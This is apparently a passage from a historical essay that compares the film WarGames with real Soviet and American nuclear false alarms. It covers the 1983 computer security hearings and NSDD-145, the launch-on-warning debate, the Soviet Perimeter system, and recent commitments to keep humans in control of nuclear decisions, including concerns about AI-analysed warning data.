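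Earlier Soviet false alarms also support Podvig's view. On 13 January 1978, during a senior party official's visit to a radar site in the Far East, the commander ran the live computer in training mode without telling his superiors. An imaginary missile attack from China appeared at every higher command post, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 a computer treated an American missile track used for calibration as real. Neither alarm set off the launch procedure. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. But these incidents all came before the tension of 1983, so they are weaker evidence of how Andropov's government would have behaved.

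Podvig's account partly allows for Blair's fear. He accepts that the Soviet system could technically launch on warning, although he thinks the leaders would have found it extremely risky. Chatham House takes a position between the two men, saying that Petrov's report calmed a situation that could have led to the preliminary command. Podvig agrees that the General Staff could have sought no more than that command. Issuing it would still have been a serious step, because it would have removed a physical barrier to launch while the leaders believed an attack might be under way.

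Two kinds of document could largely settle the dispute. The General Staff's log for that night would show how seriously its officers took the alarm before Petrov's assessment arrived, and whether anyone contacted Andropov. The launch rules in force in September 1983 would show whether the leaders could order a strike before an explosion on Soviet soil. Neither is public, and Podvig calls the documentary record of Soviet nuclear accidents "virtually nonexistent". He relies on memoirs, interviews and a few former insiders.

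Podvig has the better case on present evidence, because he can point to specific steps between the alarm and a launch. Blair's conclusion depends on a prediction about how frightened leaders would act. Petrov probably shortened an alarm that someone above him would have recognised as false, though he could not have counted on that when he made his report.

### A secret until the 1990s

The Soviet Union kept the incident secret, so nobody judging the plausibility of *WarGames* in 1983 could have had it in mind. Votintsev disclosed it in memoirs that a Russian military history journal published in 1993. Hoffman's interview with Petrov in the Washington Post brought it to a wide Western readership in February 1999.

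The incident has little in common with the film's third link, because it involved no simulation or intruder. Cosmos 1382 detected real sunlight, which the software misread. The training data of January 1978 are a much closer Soviet match. Petrov's role resembles the fifth link, because he too doubted a high-confidence computer warning. But the film's officers wait for the bases to report, whereas Petrov gave his answer while any real missiles would still have been in flight.

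## What experts made of the film and of automation

In 1983, every major American news organisation asked government and military officials whether the events of *WarGames* could happen, according to the scholar Stephanie Schulte, cited by Mandel (2021) in *Is this a game, or is it real?* The answers are hard to compare because the plot depends on several events, and an expert could think the break-in likely but a war started by a machine impossible, or the other way round.

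### Could a stranger dial in?

Willis Ware, the RAND computer scientist who advised the screenwriters, had helped design the software for NORAD's computer, according to *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016). He told the writers that the machine was supposed to be closed to outside lines, but that some officers wanted to work from home at weekends and left a port open, so anyone who dialled the right number could get in. Ware had already warned in a 1967 paper that a skilled user of a shared network could get into secret and unclassified files alike.

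Lasker gave MEL Magazine much the same version of the conversation. Neither account includes a case of anyone reaching the live warning computers by telephone. An officer working at the weekend would more plausibly have wanted access to a computer that held paperwork than to one that ran the warning displays, and breaking into a paperwork computer would not have let Lightman set off the film's crisis.

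Experts on television were more dismissive. smoliva.blog's *Computer Chronicles Revisited, Part 7* recaps a programme whose presenter said experts put the chance of hackers entering top-secret defence programs at essentially zero. Weinstein (2010), in *1983 TV News Video*, describes another expert who firmly distinguished real American missile systems from those in the film, but thought it "simple" to break into other computers by trying every possible nine-digit password. The modem shown sent 300 bits, or about 30 characters, a second, so just transmitting all one billion passwords would have taken more than nine years.

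President Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about arms talks, he described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress and asked General Vessey, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey replied a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think."

Vessey's reply concerned only the break-in, not the whole plot. He had passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had once worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Kaplan writes that Latham knew the NSA had long been hacking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and reasoned that those countries could one day do the same to the United States. Kaplan's account doesn't suggest that Latham looked into whether a computer could start a war. Reagan had little need for an inquiry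 into whether a simulated attack could appear on NORAD's screens, since newspapers had reported one in November 1979.

Fifteen months of memos and studies led to a presidential directive, NSDD-145, which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a draft with almost the same title, has a catalogue date of 1 September 1983, so officials seem to have started writing within three months of his question. NSDD-145 replaced PD-24, an earlier directive on protecting telecommunications, and continued some of its programmes.

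The released text of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), is about interception and unauthorised access. It contains nothing on missile warning or launch, although censors removed at least one paragraph. The directive made the director of the NSA "national manager" for the security of government systems. Kaplan writes that it also put the agency in charge of business and personal computers, but under the released text the government would only encourage and advise private companies and, where appropriate, assist them. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, still objected to giving such a role to an agency that was barred from spying on Americans, and Congress passed his law overriding the directive.

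### What the House subcommittee found

A House subcommittee opened hearings on computer security on 26 September 1983, by coincidence the date of Petrov's alarm. Members watched a clip from *WarGames*, then questioned Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old from a Wisconsin hacker group called the 414s. The group had got into a computer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, because nobody had changed the default password printed in the manufacturer's manual. Patrick said that hackers had then created an account there named "Joshua".

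Ware testified in October that most computers allowed unlimited guesses at a password, and said he saw no reason not to disconnect a caller after three or five failures. Lightman's patient guessing in the film would therefore have been a realistic way into many computers of the time.

The subcommittee nevertheless concluded in its report, *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (House Committee on Science and Technology, 1984), that the greatest threat came from people with authorised access, despite the media attention to hackers. It also found that systems holding classified national security data had stringent controls, which other systems often lacked. Ware told the members that the Defense Department faced foreign powers with the money to attack its computers or buy its staff, but that it investigated people before giving them access, while many companies checked hardly anyone.

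This finding makes the second link of the plot believable for an ordinary office or laboratory computer, but much less believable for NORAD's. The subcommittee was warning about deliberate abuse by insiders, but NORAD's experience loosely fits, since its staff and contractors had authorised access to the systems whose tests sent false reports of attack over live lines in 1979 and 1980.

### How close did the real alarms come?

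*Nuclear War and Computer-Generated Nuclear Alerts* (Campbell, 1985) was kinder to the film's treatment of the false alarm. Campbell, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University, called the film "farfetched in some respects" but thought that the alarm of 3 June 1980 came close to it. He was thinking of the picture of submarine missiles arriving within minutes and the officer who must decide whether to believe it. The simulated attack of November 1979 would have been a better match.

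Campbell also overstated how close the June alarm came to a decision on war. He wrote that if it had lasted a few minutes longer, someone would have woken the president, and that in practice an unelected duty officer would decide whether to fight. The alarm did last much longer, but nobody called the conference that would have brought in the president.

Borning, like most people who had reviewed the real alarms of 1979 and 1980, thought the United States had been "nowhere near" launching its missiles. His two main reasons were that the procedures relied on human judgment, with enough time for people to notice that a computer was wrong, and that they called for confirmation from an independent set of sensors.

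He did not expect this protection to hold as well in a crisis. Officers who already feared an attack would be slower to blame the computer, and each side would be watching the other. The Soviet Union may have seen some of the American preparations on 3 June. If Soviet forces had raised their own readiness in response, American officers would have had a real sign of danger as well as the false one. The Pentagon detected no such response. When a reporter asked Thomas Ross, an assistant secretary of defense, about the risk that each side's alerts would prompt further alerts by the other, he answered, "I'm going to duck that question."

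Borning and Campbell both used a night in November 1956 to show how this might happen. Britain and France had attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal, Soviet troops were crushing a revolt in Hungary, and Moscow had hinted at rocket attacks on London and Paris. Within hours, American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets were actually a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president home, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a planned exercise. Each report would have been easy to dismiss on its own, but together that week they looked like the start of a war. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that they might set off NATO's war plan, which then called for a single massive nuclear attack.

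Borning pointed out that, as far as the public knew, the American and Soviet warning systems had never both been on high alert at the same time.

### The case for speed

The people who wanted a faster response had serious reasons. Short flight times and vulnerable silos made launch on warning attractive, and *WarGames* adds the unreliability of people. Campbell observed that a computer does not drink, get bored or suffer from stress, and reported that about 115,000 Americans in the armed forces had duties closely connected with nuclear weapons. The Defense Department removed about 5,000 of them as unfit in each year from 1975 to 1977. In 1975, drug abuse accounted for 1,970 removals and alcohol for 169.

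These figures do not support the film's first premise, that sane and sober officers would refuse to fire. They count people who failed a screening programme designed to find those unfit for the work. Campbell himself did not want to hand the job to machines, because engineers can prepare a computer for a single unplanned incident but not for every way several might combine.

Richard Garwin made a moral case for launch on warning, which he considered a necessary deterrent, according to Schaefer's *'Launch On Warning'* (1981). Missiles reserved for it would not be aimed at Soviet silos, so they could not be used for a surprise first strike. Garwin admitted that no safeguards could remove all chance of error, but he thought the risk worth taking.

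He also argued that such a system would not necessarily make an accidental launch more likely. Missiles would fire only on receiving a long coded order, and the odds of random noise matching the code were tiny. Borning accepted the arithmetic but thought it misleading, because it left out everything else that could go wrong. A correctly coded order could still be sent in response to a false alarm.

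### The case against

Several of the critics had spent their careers inside the nuclear establishment. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, objected to a "preprogrammed President" who could only approve a decision that others had made in advance. William Perry, who had run Pentagon research under Carter and was enthusiastic about military electronics, said that launch on warning "amounts to turning over the decision to start World War III."

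Others doubted the need for haste. Paul Warnke, a former arms negotiator, pointed out that even a perfect strike on the silos would destroy less than a third of America's strategic nuclear force. The main disagreement was probably over whether the land-based missiles had to survive. If the submarines could retaliate on their own, a president could wait and accept the loss of those missiles. But official doctrine required every part of the force to survive, which made waiting look reckless.

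Borning also noted that if a country distrusted its warning system, it would probably activate launch on warning only in a crisis, when false alarms are most dangerous and officers are least inclined to doubt them.

Bruce Blair testified that US forces were already geared for launch on warning because of "low confidence" that the country could absorb an attack and then retaliate. Command was a weak point as much as the missiles were. Headquarters and communication lines might not survive the first explosions, so the order to retaliate would have to go out before them. Explosions are the surest proof that an attack is real, but waiting for them can seem like giving up the chance to retaliate. A launch-under-attack plan, here meaning one that does not wait for explosions, therefore puts pressure on everyone to accept weaker proof. Blair granted that the warning system was "fairly fault tolerant",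 but not tolerant enough to be relied on so heavily.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders had even less time. By Borning's figures, the Pershing II missiles that NATO was deploying in Europe would arrive within 12 minutes of launch. Partly in response, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliating after its leaders were dead, which went on duty in 1985. As David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand*, the leaders could activate the system in advance during a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and lost contact with the General Staff, a few duty officers in a deep bunker would decide whether to launch. They could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version but decided against building it.

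Perimeter is the closest real counterpart to WOPR, but its purpose was to let leaders who doubted a warning hold off on launching. Because it would act only after detecting explosions, they could activate it and wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible if they were killed. The danger was that the last human step fell to officers in a bunker who would have been cut off from their superiors, with instruments indicating that the war had begun and instructions for what to do next.

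### What a person in the loop can do

Pavel Podvig doubts that such a step guarantees much, and he cites an American case. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, he points out that officers at SAC and the Pentagon gave great weight to a display of random numbers even though their direct sensor data showed no attack. They were following checklists that required them to act. He suggests it might have helped if one of the options had been "I don't trust this thing and have no idea why it behaves like this."

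Hart and Goldwater had asked whether anyone could write a checklist for every situation, or whether officers should balance the checklist against their own judgment. Podvig sees a problem with relying on judgment too, because people who design procedures on the assumption that the Soviet Union may attack at any minute train their officers to think the same way. The senators also worried that an enemy might feed false data into the system to confuse its operators. An officer taught to expect this has a reason to distrust an all-clear as well as an alarm.

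Podvig's argument is strongest for the Threat Assessment Conference of 3 June and SAC's second alert on 6 June, when officers already had good reason to think the data were false. It is weaker for the first order to start the bombers' engines, a precaution that an officer could take without believing the screen. The record supports a narrower conclusion than Podvig's remark that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The officers' judgment worked, though slowly, because they had evidence other than the faulty display.

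Artificial intelligence could take away the ability to check a warning this way. Podvig asks readers to imagine that the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI program instead of a row of numbers. In 1980 a call to NORAD could settle the matter because staff there could see what their own sensors were reporting. The call would be much less use if nobody at NORAD knew how the program had reached its conclusion. Borning raised an early form of this worry in 1987, when the armed forces were starting to use computers to merge data from many sources into one picture. He wrote that the more data the computers combined, the less time people would have to check the result, and that a computer would not usually indicate when a situation was beyond its limits.

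### Promises of human control

Governments have since formally promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 committed the country to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use them. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, the annual US defence act made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions".

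These commitments rule out the film's last link, a computer that fires missiles by itself, but address the third less fully. The statement by Biden and Xi covers the decision but not the information on which a president would base it. The American review does cover that information, but a person can be present at every stage, as officers were in June 1980, and still have no good way to check what the screen shows. None of the three texts bars AI from analysing warning data or requires that officers be able to check its conclusions against the sensors themselves.
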